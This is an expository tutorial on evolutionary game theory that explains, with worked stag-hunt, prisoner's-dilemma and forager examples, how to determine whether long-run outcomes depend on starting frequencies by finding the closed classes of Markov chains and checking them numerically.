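# How to tell whether the long-run outcome of an evolutionary game depends on its starting frequencies

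## What it means for an outcome to depend on the starting frequencies

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or disappear in a population when the success of each behaviour depends on how common the others are. Each member of the population follows a strategy, and strategies that earn more gain followers, either because their users leave more offspring or because others copy them. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes the result as a feedback loop in which the frequencies of the strategies determine what each one earns, and the earnings change the frequencies.

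This loop may lead every population to the same outcome, or the outcome may depend on where the population began. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in a Tanner lecture, illustrates the difference with two men in a rowing boat. If both are so tired that each would rather sit still whatever the other does, not rowing takes over in a large population of such men paired at random. If instead each man has a single oar, so that one man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles, either habit may take over, depending on the initial mix of rowers and non-rowers.

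### The stag hunt and its threshold

The boat with one oar each is a version of the stag hunt, a game that goes back to a story in Rousseau. In Skyrms (2001), *The Stag Hunt*, a hunter who goes after stag earns 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who goes after hare earns 3 whatever the partner does. These earnings are called payoffs. The frequency of a strategy is the share of the population using it. The population state is the full description of the population at one moment, which in this game is a single number, the share x of stag hunters.

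With random partners a stag hunter earns 4x on average. That beats the hare hunter's 3 only when x is above three quarters.

Predicting what happens next also requires an update rule, which is a rule for how individuals change strategy. Under imitation, an individual looks at someone else and may copy that person's strategy, usually with a higher probability the higher its payoff. Under best response, an individual picks the strategy with the highest payoff against the whole population. Mutation is a random change of strategy regardless of payoffs, and the term covers mistakes and deliberate experiments as well as genetic mutation.

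In *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions*, Golman and Page (2009) point out that an imitator must know how well others are doing but hardly has to calculate, while a best responder must know the full distribution of actions and work out the payoff of each. They find that the choice between these rules doesn't affect where a large population ends up in a stag hunt with only two strategies, but it can when there are more.

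Under pure imitation, a strategy that is absent at the start or dies out later stays absent, because nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses. A best responder can introduce it. Kehagias (2025), in *Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players*, uses "best response" for a rule by which a player switches to the strategy of one of the currently best-paid players. That rule is imitation in the terms used here, so a lost strategy cannot return under it. Because papers use these names differently, a reader has to check how each one defines its rule.

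The standard equation for a very large population is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978. Write xᵢ for the frequency of strategy i, πᵢ for its average payoff and π̄ for the average payoff in the whole population. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄).

A strategy that earns more than the average grows, at a rate equal to the difference. One can derive the equation from inheritance, or from imitation in which people copy better-paid others with a probability proportional to the gain. In the stag hunt the average payoff is 4x² + 3(1 − x). Subtracting this from the stag hunter's 4x leaves (1 − x)(4x − 3), so

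dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

The first two factors are positive whenever both strategies are present, so the sign of the change depends only on 4x − 3. A population with 74% stag hunters gives them 2.96 against the hare hunters' 3, so stag hunting declines, which lowers its payoff further, and in the end nobody hunts stag. A population with 76% gives them 3.04 and ends with everyone hunting stag. Neither change is slow, even though both starts are close to the balance point. From 74%, the share falls below 1% after about 5.8 units of time, and from 76% it passes 99% after about 7.3. (One unit is the time in which a strategy that kept earning one point above the average would grow by a factor of about 2.7.) At exactly 75% nothing changes, but the smallest disturbance sends the population toward one of these two outcomes.

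Other two-strategy games need only a small extension. Let strategy A earn a against A and b against B, and let B earn c against A and d against B. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, sort the possibilities:

- If a > c and d > b, each strategy does best among its own kind. The population ends up all A or all B depending on the start, and the threshold share of A is (d − b)/(a − b − c + d). The stag hunt gives 3/4.
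- If one strategy is better against both, it takes over from any start that contains it.
- If a < c and b > d, each strategy does best when it is rare, and the population settles at one stable mixture.
- If a = c and b = d, payoffs never differ and every mixture stays as it is.

Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, count 49 types of replicator dynamics for three strategies. They know of no full classification for more than three, so for those games one has to study the particular model.

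### The same hunt with twenty people

Real populations are finite and subject to chance. Suppose 20 hunters each play against all the others. In each update, one hunter is picked at random, and then another is picked as a model. If the two use different strategies, the hunter copies the model with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the model's average payoff minus the hunter's own. A hunter is more likely to copy a model with a higher payoff, but sometimes copies one with a lower payoff than its own. Traulsen and Hauert analyse this rule with an extra parameter for the strength of selection, which is set to 1 here.

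Suppose 15 of the 20 hunt stag. Each stag hunter meets 14 other stag hunters among 19 partners and so earns 2.95 on average, just under the hare hunters' 3. The next update raises the number of stag hunters to 16 with probability 9.6%, lowers it to 14 with probability 10.1%, and otherwise leaves it at 15. These probabilities depend only on the current number of stag hunters, not on how the population reached it, so the process is a Markov chain. It has 21 states, from 0 stag hunters to 20.

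When everybody hunts hare, or everybody hunts stag, there is nobody different to copy, so the population never changes. A state that the process cannot leave is called an absorbing state. Larger sets of states can trap a process in the same way, and these are called closed classes. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) notes that under imitation generally, a population that reaches a single strategy cannot leave it without mutation or exploration. From any other start, the 20 hunters eventually reach one of the two absorbing states with probability one.

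Under pure imitation, the outcome can depend on the start in a rather trivial way, because players cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses. Even in the game of the tired rowers, a population in which everyone rows will go on rowing, although idling could spread if even one person idled. So the informative comparison is between starts in which every strategy is present.

### When the start fixes the outcome, and when it fixes the odds

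In the replicator equation, the starting frequencies fully determine the outcome, so every population that starts with 74% stag hunters ends with none. In the random model with 20 hunters, they determine only the probability of each outcome. Under the copying rule above, the chance that everyone ends up hunting stag is 0.8% from 10 stag hunters, 29% from 14, 46% from 15, 64% from 16 and 91% from 18. A start of 14, or 70%, is clearly below the deterministic threshold, yet more than a quarter of such populations end up all hunting stag. A single simulation from a given start is therefore very weak evidence about how a random model behaves.

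How gradually the odds change depends on the model. Suppose the same 20 people use best response, with one randomly chosen hunter revising at a time. With 15 stag hunters, a hare hunter sees 15 among the 19 others and would earn 3.16 from stag, so he switches. A stag hunter sees only 14 and would earn 2.95 from stag, so he also switches. The first hunter to revise therefore determines the outcome, which is all stag with probability one quarter and all hare with probability three quarters. From every other start the outcome is certain. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, plotted the probability of ending in full cooperation from each starting number of cooperators, for a stag hunt with other payoffs and populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. They recovered the sharp step of the replicator equation only when many games took place between updates.

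A deterministic model can also give probabilities for its outcomes if the analyst does not know the starting frequencies. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) describes the replicator outcome of a stag hunt this way, as the chance that the population starts on one side of the threshold or the other. If every initial share of stag hunters is equally likely, 75% of populations end up hunting hare. This 75% comes from not knowing the start, so it no longer applies once the initial share is known, whereas the 46% for the group of 20 still does. Papers report both kinds of number as the probability of an outcome, so they are easy to confuse.

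### Influences that fade, and chaos

The starting frequencies can also affect a population early on without affecting its long-run outcome. For example, foragers might choose between a rich patch, which yields 3 to a forager alone there and 1 to each of two who share it, and a poor patch that always yields 2. If foragers are paired at random and a share x choose the rich patch, its average yield is 3 − 2x, which equals 2 when x is one half. The rich patch gains visitors when x is below one half and loses them when x is above it. Populations that start with 5% and 95% at the rich patch therefore differ at first, but both approach 50%. Anyone who stopped the simulation too soon would wrongly conclude that the long-run outcome depends on the start.

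Mutation can make the influence of the starting frequencies fade even in a stag hunt. Levin and Loch-Temzelides (2025), in *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature*, model plants that trade carbon for nutrients with soil fungi, assuming that the trade benefits plants only once enough of them take part. Without mutation, a population that starts above the threshold moves to full partnership and one that starts below it abandons the partnership, permanently in both cases. If plants sometimes switch at random, however rarely, the population eventually leaves each of these states and later returns to it, and the long-run share of time it spends in each is the same from every start. When mutation is rare, leaving a state can take a very long time, so for a population observed over a short period the start may be all that matters.

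Chaos is different from dependence of the long-run outcome on the starting frequencies, although the two are described in similar words. A deterministic process is chaotic when tiny differences between two starts grow until the paths look unrelated. Ramírez, Datseris and Traulsen (2025), in *Chaos and noise in evolutionary game dynamics*, study a four-strategy game that is chaotic under the replicator equation. The frequencies never settle down or repeat, and a slight change in the start makes any forecast of the exact state unreliable. Yet the paths stay on the same attractor, a set of states to which the process returns from all nearby starts. The average frequencies along the path match the single rest point at which all four strategies are present (about 27%, 22%, 24% and 27%). The start therefore affects the population's state at a given time but not the long-run pattern.

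Chaotic models can also depend on the start in the stronger sense. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, study a game in which many agents choose between two congestible options and adjust in discrete steps. For some parameter values they find a single long-run pattern of visits to the possible states. For others, several patterns coexist, including a chaotic one beside a regular cycle, and the start determines which one the population follows. Starts should be compared by the long-run share of time spent in each state, or by an average such as the mean payoff, because two paths can differ at step 10,000 and still follow the same long-run pattern.

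### The questions to put to a model

The following questions work best in this order, because each relies on the answers before it.

1. What is the state? The strategy frequencies may not be enough. Skyrms describes a stag hunt in which people also learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters find one another and can prosper even in a group where random pairing would have finished them off, so two groups with equal shares of stag hunters but different habits of association need not share a fate.
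2. Which sets of states can the process never leave once inside? If there is only one such set in a finite random model, the start cannot matter for ever. In a deterministic model the corresponding search is for attractors.
3. What are the odds of each outcome from each start? In a deterministic model they are all zero or one, and the work lies in finding the boundary.
4. Does mutation change the answer? In the stag hunt it does. Skyrms reports that with a small amount of chance variation the population spends almost all its time hunting hare, including populations that began with everyone hunting stag.
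5. Over what time? A long-run result can come quickly or hopelessly late. Glenn Ellison, whose 1993 work Skyrms discusses, placed the players on a circle and let them play only with neighbours. The long-run result was still mostly hare hunting, but the population got there much faster than under random pairing.

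## Finding the closed classes of a finite population model

In a finite random model, the long-run share of time the population spends in each state is independent of its starting state if and only if the model has one closed class.

If the model has two closed classes, the long-run outcome depends on the starting state, because a population that begins in one class never visits the other. With only one closed class, the starting state stops mattering in the long run. Some sequence of possible moves leads into the class from every other state, so the chance that the population is still outside it shrinks towards zero over time. Once the population is inside, the effect of where it entered also fades.

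MIT OpenCourseWare's *Finite-State Markov Chains* derives this second step from the transition matrix M, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step. The same entry of Mᵗ is the probability of being in j after t steps. Each entry in a column of Mᵗ⁺¹ is a weighted average of the entries in that column of Mᵗ. If every entry of M is at least some α > 0, each step multiplies the gap between the largest and smallest entry of a column by 1 − 2α or less. The rows therefore converge to the same values, so the starting state does not affect the long-run probabilities. Most population models have zeros in M, but the argument also works if some power of M has none. For a closed class of r states that does not cycle in the sense explained below, every power from (r − 1)² + 1 onwards has no zeros within the class.

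Textbooks often use the term "recurrent class" instead of "closed class". Lecture notes from Ulm University show that the two are the same in a finite chain. States outside every closed class are transient, so the population eventually leaves them for good.

### Reducible chains with one closed class

A chain is reducible if the process cannot get from some state to some other, but this doesn't show that the long-run outcome depends on the start. Suppose that among the 20 stag hunt players who copy one another, a stag hunter occasionally switches to hare by accident, while no hare hunter ever switches to stag by accident. The population can then reach the all-hare state from any other state and can never leave it. The chain is reducible because the population cannot get from all hare back to all stag, yet all hare is the only closed class, so the population ends there from every start.

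A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities for the states that one more step leaves unchanged. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a chain has only one such distribution if and only if it has one closed class, with or without transient states. With c closed classes, there are c independent stationary distributions, and any weighted average of them is also stationary. If a program returns a single stationary distribution for a chain with several closed classes, the weights in that average are arbitrary and don't indicate the odds of each outcome.

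### Periodic classes

Even with one closed class, the starting state can affect when the population visits each state in that class. Suppose 21 foragers choose between the rich and the poor patch described earlier, and all of them revise at once, each choosing the patch that would yield more given the current split. The rich patch yields more when fewer than half of them are there, so everyone goes there next if 10 or fewer are there now, and everyone leaves if 11 or more are. From then on, the whole group moves back and forth between the patches.

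This chain has one closed class, which contains two states, one with no foragers at the rich patch and one with all 21 there. A population that starts with 10 foragers at the rich patch has all 21 there at odd steps, while one that starts with 11 has all 21 there at even steps from step 2 on. Both populations spend half their time in each state, so the long-run shares don't depend on the start, but the state at any given step does.

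The period of a class is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps in which a state can return to itself, which is 2 for the foragers. If any state in the class can stay as it is for one step, the period is 1 and the effect of where in the class the process started fades. This is usual when one player revises at a time, because that player may keep the current strategy. In *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous–Time Finite State Space Games*, Grassi (2026) has players act whenever their own random clocks ring. Probabilities in such continuous-time chains converge without any condition on the period. Grassi proves that if there is only one closed class, the long-run averages along a path are the same from every start, even if there are transient states.

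### The procedure

Finding the closed classes takes four steps.

1. List the states. With N players and m strategies, there are (N + m − 1)! / (N! (m − 1)!) ways to divide the players among the strategies. This gives 231 states for 20 players and three strategies, and 176,851 for 100 players and four strategies. (A changing game or a network needs a fuller state.)
2. Draw an arrow from each state to every state that it can move to in one step, however small the probability.
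3. Find the strongly connected components. These are the groups of states that can all reach one another, and every state belongs to exactly one of them. A standard method, Robert Tarjan's algorithm of 1972, does this in time proportional to the number of states and arrows.
4. Keep the components that no arrow leaves. These are the closed classes, and a finite chain always has at least one.

The amount of work depends mostly on how many players revise at once. With 100 players, four strategies and one reviser at a time, each state has at most 12 arrows to other states, and the whole graph has about 2.1 million. If all players revise independently at the same time, a state in which all four strategies are present can usually move to any of the 176,851 states, and the graph has more than 27 billion arrows. Such models need a shortcut, which a theorem provides for many of them (see below).

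### A chain of ten states, worked in full

Kehagias studies a small model that illustrates all four steps. Three players meet in pairs and play 1,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player scores 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for cooperating against a defector. The three strategies are C, which always cooperates; D, which always defects; and T, or tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. After each generation, one randomly chosen player adopts the strategy of the highest-scoring player, choosing between tied strategies with equal probability.

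A model with three players and three strategies has ten states. The table below gives each player's total payoff in every state and the possible moves to other states. With the remaining probability, the state stays the same.

| Players using C, D, T | Payoff per player | Moves to other states |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | C 6,000 | none |
| 0, 3, 0 | D 4,000 | none |
| 0, 0, 3 | T 6,000 | none |
| 2, 1, 0 | C 4,000; D 8,000 | to 1, 2, 0 (probability 2/3) |
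| 1, 2, 0 | C 2,000; D 6,000 | to 0, 3, 0 (1/3) |
| 0, 2, 1 | D 4,002; T 3,998 | to 0, 3, 0 (1/3) |
| 0, 1, 2 | D 4,004; T 4,999 | to 0, 0, 3 (1/3) |
| 1, 1, 1 | C 4,000; D 6,002; T 4,999 | to 0, 2, 1 (1/3); to 1, 2, 0 (1/3) |
| 2, 0, 1 | C and T 6,000 | to 3, 0, 0 (1/6); to 1, 0, 2 (1/3) |
| 1, 0, 2 | C and T 6,000 | to 0, 0, 3 (1/6); to 2, 0, 1 (1/3) |

Only the last two states can reach each other, so they form one component and each of the other eight states is a component by itself, for nine in total. Arrows leave six of these components. The other three are the uniform populations, and they are the model's closed classes. Because there is more than one closed class, the long-run outcome can depend on the starting frequencies.

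The arrows also show where each start can lead. The population always ends with everyone defecting if it starts in the first row of mixed states or at 1, 2, 0; 0, 2, 1; or 1, 1, 1. From 0, 1, 2 it always ends with everyone playing tit for tat. The two states without defectors can end in either all C or all T. The starts 0, 2, 1 and 0, 1, 2 contain the same two strategies but lead to different outcomes, because tit for tat against unconditional defection is in effect a stag hunt, in which a lone tit-for-tat player has nobody to cooperate with.

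The table also shows an error in the paper. Kehagias states, leaving the proof for later, that a population of N players ends in all C or all T if twice the number of C players plus the number of D players is less than N + 1. With three players, the state 1, 1, 1 meets this condition, because 2 + 1 is less than 4, but it always ends in all D. Even the all-D state meets it. The claim is correct if N + 1 is replaced by N − 1, which is Kehagias's own threshold for tit for tat to have the highest payoff. Each switch to T then lowers the sum, so T keeps the highest payoff until no defectors remain.

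Small details of a rule can change the number of closed classes. If tied players kept their own strategies, the states 2, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 2 would have no moves out, and the model would have five closed classes instead of three. It's safer to compute payoffs in whole numbers where possible, since a rounding error can break an intended tie and so change the number of classes.

### Two checks on the answer

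Both checks use the transition matrix, and either one shows whether there is a single closed class.

For the first, let n be the number of states and add up M + M² + ... + Mⁿ. There is one closed class exactly when some column of this sum is entirely positive. The entry in row i and column j is positive if the process can get from i to j in at most n steps. If j can be reached from i at all, n steps are enough, because a route that visits no state twice has at most n − 1 steps and a shortest loop back to the same state has at most n. A fully positive column j therefore means that every state can reach j. With two closed classes no such j exists, since neither class can reach the other. The sum is needed because a single power of M can mislead. In the foragers' chain, for example, every power has a zero in each column. The sum for the ten-state chain has no fully positive column, because the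 all-C row is positive only in the all-C column and the all-D row is zero there.

For large models the matrix is too big. With 176,851 states, for example, it has 31 billion entries. An equivalent search needs much less computation. It follows arrows from any state into a closed class, picks a state there, and traces all arrows backwards from it. If the backward search reaches every state, there is only one closed class.

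The second check uses eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which some nonzero row vector v satisfies vM = λv. LibreTexts' *The Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors of Stochastic Matrices* explains that 1 is always an eigenvalue, and that the number of times it occurs equals the number of closed classes. The ten-state chain has the eigenvalues 1 (three times), 5/6, 2/3 (three times), 1/3 (twice) and 1/6, which confirms that it has three closed classes. Only eigenvalues exactly equal to 1 count, because a closed class with period d contributes d eigenvalues of size 1, spaced evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane. For example, the foragers' two-state cycle is one closed class with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

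The eigenvalue check is less reliable than the column check on a computer. Suppose a two-state chain moves from the first state to the second with probability p and back with probability q. Its second eigenvalue is 1 − p − q. If p and q are both 10⁻¹⁷, double-precision arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, so the check counts two closed classes when there is only one. The column check avoids this error if the program records only whether each move is possible.

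### What the update rule implies

The update rule often settles much of the question before any computation.

**Imitation without mutation.** Every uniform population is absorbing, so a model with m strategies has at least m closed classes. If players sometimes copy even a worse-paid person, as the 20 stag hunters do, these are the only closed classes, because any strategy that is present can spread to the whole population by chance. If players copy only the best paid, there may be more. As before, the answer depends on where the starts that contain every strategy lead. The ten-state chain has only one such start, 1, 1, 1 (one player using each strategy), and it always ends in all D.

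Under best response, a player can adopt a strategy that no one currently uses, so a uniform population is absorbing only if its strategy is a best reply to itself. For example, two people play rock-paper-scissors, and at each step one of them, chosen at random, revises. If both play rock, the reviser switches to paper. The rock player, when chosen, then switches to scissors, and the paper player later switches to rock. The population keeps cycling through the three states in which the players use different strategies. These states form the only closed class, and the three uniform states are transient. If the players copied the winner instead, the process would stop after the first copy, and each uniform state would be its own closed class. The long-run outcome therefore depends on the starting state under copying but not under best response.

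If mutation lets any player adopt any strategy with positive probability in every state, all states belong to one closed class. In *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, Miękisz (2018) uses this to conclude that populations with random mistakes have a unique stationary distribution. He calls such chains "irreducible and periodic" but must mean aperiodic.

Mutation makes the long-run outcome independent of the starting frequencies only if it connects all the strategies. Suppose that in the ten-state chain C players sometimes mutate to T and T players to C, but nobody mutates to or from D. The four states without defectors then merge into one closed class and the all-D state remains another, so the long-run outcome still depends on the starting frequencies.

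The closed classes under Kehagias's logit rule depend on whether the formula includes extinct strategies. A player adopts strategy m with probability proportional to exp(Qₘ/η), where Qₘ is the total payoff of all users of m and η is a noise parameter. Kehagias remarks that an extinct strategy never returns under any of the paper's rules. But an extinct strategy has no users, so its total payoff is 0, and because exp(0) = 1, the printed formula gives it a positive probability. Taken literally, the rule joins all the states into one closed class. Restricting the formula to the strategies in use, which seems to be the intention, makes every uniform population absorbing.

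### When the whole population revises at once

The Wright–Fisher process, a standard model from genetics, replaces the whole population at each step. Each new individual independently takes strategy i with a probability that depends on the current state. In *Extinction scenarios in evolutionary processes*, Roitershtein, Rastegar and colleagues (2019) prove that, for any rule giving those probabilities, a closed class that contains one mixture of certain strategies contains every mixture of them, including each population in which everyone plays the same one of these strategies.

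To prove this, suppose a closed class has more than one state and strategy j is present in one of them. Some state y in the class leads to that state in one step, so newcomers at y adopt j with positive probability. Because they choose independently, all of them could adopt j at once. The uniform population of j can therefore be reached from y, and since the class is closed, it contains that population. By the same argument, the class contains every other mixture of the strategies present in that state.

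Every closed class therefore contains at least one uniform population, so there can't be more closed classes than strategies. You can count them by tracing which states can be reached from each uniform population. If the strategies a newcomer can adopt depend only on which strategies are present, you only need to track the set of strategies present. With 100 players and four strategies, this reduces 176,851 states to 15 sets. Without mutation, each uniform population is absorbing, so no mixed population belongs to a closed class, and the population eventually becomes uniform with probability one.

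Roitershtein and colleagues also show that the process either has a single aperiodic class containing all the states or reaches a point after which at least one strategy, not necessarily the same one, is missing at every step. The 21 foragers fit this description because they choose independently, though with certainty, and their closed class consists of the two uniform populations.

The theorem assumes that newcomers choose independently. Roitershtein and colleagues point out that its key step does not hold in general for the Cannings model, a broader family in which individuals' numbers of offspring may depend on one another. It also fails when only one player revises at a time, as the next example shows.

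### Three ways to get the classes wrong

The first mistake is to check only for absorbing states, because a closed class can contain several states. Kehagias observes that the ten-state chain has no absorbing states apart from the uniform populations, and concludes that the population must settle on one of these. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the observation. Suppose each of 20 foragers is paired with every other in a game of choosing between a rich and a poor patch, and one forager at a time copies the best-paid forager. When 10 choose the rich patch, they average 39/19 (about 2.05) against 2 at the poor patch, so the next change is a move to the rich patch. When 11 choose it, they average 37/19 (about 1.95), so the next change is a move back. The states with 10 and 11 foragers at the rich patch therefore form a closed class, though neither is absorbing.

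This population has three closed classes. Two are the uniform states, which are the only absorbing states. The third consists of states 10 and 11, and the population moves back and forth between them forever. Every start with both patches in use leads to this third class.

Kehagias draws the same inference for rock-paper-scissors with best-paid copying. The conclusion is again true, but it needs an argument. Suppose rock is the best-paid strategy. If the next few players to revise all happen to be paper players, they switch to rock and paper dies out. Rock remains the best-paid strategy throughout, so the scissors players then switch to rock as they revise. By symmetry, the population can become uniform from any state, so there are no other closed classes.

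Another mistake is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Suppose that all 20 players in the stag hunt revise at once by best response, and that each then does the opposite with probability 0.001. Any state can follow any other, so all 21 states form one closed class. An all-hare population turns to stag only if at least 16 players slip in the same round, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. A program that discards every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ finds two closed classes, one around all hare (0 to 4 stag hunters) and one around all stag (16 to 20). With a cutoff of 10⁻¹², the program keeps the transition in which five players slip from all stag, leaving 15 stag hunters, and the population then moves to hare. The program now finds one class, but it contains only the states with 0 to 5 stag hunters instead of all 21.

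Even without a cutoff, a computer may round a tiny positive probability to zero. Under the logit formula as Kehagias prints it, three players who all defect have a total payoff of 12,000. If η is 10, the probability that a reviser picks tit for tat is about 10⁻⁵²¹, far below the smallest positive number that double precision can store (about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴). The program stores zero, so the all-D population wrongly appears to be absorbing. It is better to draw the arrows by checking whether the rule allows each move, and to keep the computed probabilities for later.

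The third mistake is to treat a transition as impossible because it has not occurred in simulations. Under the copying rule for the 20 stag hunt players, a population with five players hunting stag can end up all hunting stag, but only in about one run in a million. This would almost certainly not occur in 1,000 runs. If an event doesn't occur in 1,000 independent runs, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.3%.

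The same error can make a mixture look permanent. For a family of games with one stable mixture, Roitershtein and colleagues prove that the expected time before a strategy dies out grows at least exponentially with population size, under an extra condition on how strongly the population returns to the mixture. A simulation of a large population may therefore stay near the mixture for its entire run, even though the only closed classes are the uniform populations.

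Finding the closed classes often removes the need to rely on simulation. *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations* (Izquierdo et al., 2009) recommends rewriting a simulation model as a Markov chain, because this can reveal features that are hard to see in the code. The online textbook chapter *Our first agent-based evolutionary model* gives the same advice alongside an experiment in which 1,000 players, 500 using each strategy at the start, play a coordination game in 1,000 runs. Such a model has only 1,001 states, so a program can list every possible transition and find the closed classes exactly.

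## Choosing a complete state: changing games, remembered moves and networks

A search for closed classes gives the right answer only if each state is complete, meaning that it contains everything that affects the probabilities of the next step. The strategy frequencies alone may not form a complete state, as with Skyrms's hunters who choose their partners. Someone who tracks only the frequencies will then see the same starting frequencies lead to different outcomes, and may attribute to chance what was due to a difference in the starting states.

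A proposed state is incomplete if two populations can share it and still have different next-step probabilities. A detail that never affects the next step can be left out. For example, 20 named hunters can choose between stag and hare in 2²⁰ (about a million) ways, but if everyone meets everyone, it is enough to track the number choosing stag, which has 21 possible values.

### Games that change with play

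Overgrazing makes a pasture poorer, so herders who fail to cooperate this year may face a different game next year. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Game Transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) models such feedback on a network where each pair of neighbours has its own game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit, which is b₁ in game 1 and a smaller b₂ in game 2. A defector does nothing. After each round one random player dies and is replaced by a copy of a neighbour, with slightly better chances for neighbours who earned more.

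Then each pair's game can change, with probabilities that depend on its present game and on how many of the two players cooperated. The model therefore needs three matrices: P(2) if both cooperated, P(1) if one did, and P(0) if neither did. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a pair now playing game i plays game j next.

Su and colleagues ask whether the starting shares of the *games*, rather than of the strategies, affect the outcome. Their model has no mutation, so a finite population always ends up all cooperating or all defecting. They define the outcome as the strategy that selection favours. Selection favours cooperation if one cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than one defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

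A complete state lists every player's strategy and every pair's game. For 100 players with four neighbours each, there are 200 pairs and, with two games, 2³⁰⁰ states (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Su and colleagues avoid this by following a single pair. The pair can consist of two cooperators (CC), one player of each kind (CD) or two defectors (DD), and it can be playing any of n games, which gives 3n states. Their matrix M for the pair has these blocks:

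| From | To CC | To CD | To DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | P(2)/2 | P(2)/2 | 0 |
| CD | P(1)/3 | P(1)/3 | P(1)/3 |
| DD | 0 | P(0)/2 | P(0)/2 |

M has zeros because only one player changes strategy at a time, so two cooperators cannot become two defectors in one step. The factors 1/2 and 1/3 only make each row add up to one. The true probabilities depend on the rest of the network, but M only needs to show which moves are possible. The starting games affect the outcome if and only if M has more than one closed class.

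Su and colleagues work through two examples, each with two games. In one, the game never changes, so all three matrices are the identity matrix. In the other, mutual cooperation leads to game 1 and anything else leads to game 2. The table shows which states a pair can move to next in each example. CD2, for example, means a cooperator and a defector playing game 2.

| Pair now | Next, if the game never changes | Next, if only mutual cooperation leads to game 1 |
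|---|---|---|
| CC1 | CC1, CD1 | CC1, CD1 |
| CC2 | CC2, CD2 | CC1, CD1 |
| CD1 | CC1, CD1, DD1 | CC2, CD2, DD2 |
| CD2 | CC2, CD2, DD2 | CC2, CD2, DD2 |
| DD1 | CD1, DD1 | CD2, DD2 |
| DD2 | CD2, DD2 | CD2, DD2 |

If the game never changes, M has two closed classes, one with the three game 1 states and one with the three game 2 states. The column test from the previous section gives the same result. Su and colleagues also derive linear equations for the shares of each kind of pair when payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction. With N players and k neighbours each, the eigenvalues of these equations are 0, −(k − 2)/(kN) and −(2k − 2)/(kN). Disturbances with negative eigenvalues die away, while a zero eigenvalue means that some combination of the shares never changes. Zero has the same role here as the eigenvalue 1 has for a transition matrix. In this example, the combination that never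 changes is the share of pairs that play game 1.

Selection then favours cooperation if the average benefit over all pairs is more than k times the cost, that is, if b₁/c > k + s(b₁ − b₂)/c, where s is the share of pairs that start in game 2. With four neighbours, a cost of 1 and benefits of 5 in game 1 and 3 in game 2, selection favours cooperation if fewer than half of the pairs start in game 2 and opposes it if more than half do.

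If only mutual cooperation leads to game 1, M has a single closed class, which contains every state except DD1, because two defectors can play game 1 only at the start. The zero eigenvalue disappears, and when every game can change in every round, selection favours cooperation if b₁/c > k − (k − 1)(b₁ − b₂)/(2c). With the same numbers as before, b₁ only has to exceed 1, whatever the starting games. The difference between changing and fixed games is larger in dense networks. With 100 neighbours, a cost of 1 and benefits that differ by 1, b₁ must exceed 50.5 when the games change with play, but between 100 and 101 when they are fixed.

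M can have one closed class when the population has several, because M describes a pair whose members keep changing strategy. Suppose that two cooperators keep whatever game they have, and that any defection leads to game 2. M then has a single closed class, made up of the three game 2 states, because one of the cooperators in a CC1 pair eventually becomes a defector. But if everyone in the population cooperates, no one becomes a defector, so a population that starts all cooperating in game 1 stays in game 1, and one that starts all cooperating in game 2 stays in game 2. M is enough to work out selection in a large mixed population, but working out where a finite population ends up requires the full state.

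### When do the starting games matter?

With two games, the starting games matter only if the game never changes. Su and colleagues prove that two closed classes of M never have a game in common and that each contains a CD pair. If there are two classes and two games, one class must have only game 1 and the other only game 2. A CD1 pair must then always keep game 1. Since it can turn into CC1 or DD1, those pairs must keep game 1 as well, and the same argument applies to game 2. All three matrices are therefore the identity matrix. With four games, the starting games can matter even if games change. For example, games 1 and 2 could change into each other, and so could games 3 and 4, with no transitions between {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

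Su and colleagues also tested M numerically. The column test agreed with the eigenvalues in all 10⁸ examples, each made of three random 4 × 4 matrices of nonnegative entries. This is weaker evidence than it seems. For a pair to keep game 1 for ever, nine entries must be exactly zero (the other three in the first row of each matrix), and a second closed class needs more zeros elsewhere. A typical random number generator returns an exact zero about once in 10¹⁶ draws, and the whole test used 4.8 × 10⁹ entries. Unless the sampling imposed zeros, which the description does not mention, every example had one closed class and the test never included the case it was meant to detect. The criterion therefore rests on the argument about pairs, not on this sample. A better numerical check would set many entries to zero at random.

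Adding a tiny positive number to every entry of the three matrices always leaves one closed class, and Su and colleagues conclude that slight noise can remove the sensitivity to the starting games. In their example with three games, a pair moves to game 1 after mutual cooperation, to game 2 after one player cooperates and the other defects, and to game 3 after mutual defection, each with probability p, and otherwise keeps its game. The starting games matter if and only if p is 0.

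Suppose each player has four neighbours and only the games of players near the vacant place can change. As p shrinks towards 0, the formula of Su and colleagues approaches the rule for fixed games with 39% of pairs in game 1, 22% in game 2 and 39% in game 3, whatever the starting shares of the games were. The formula therefore jumps at p = 0, where the starting shares matter. It assumes that the games settle long before the share of cooperators changes much, which is false in a finite population when p is very small. One strategy can then take over while most pairs are still playing their first game, so the starting shares matter almost as much as if p were 0.

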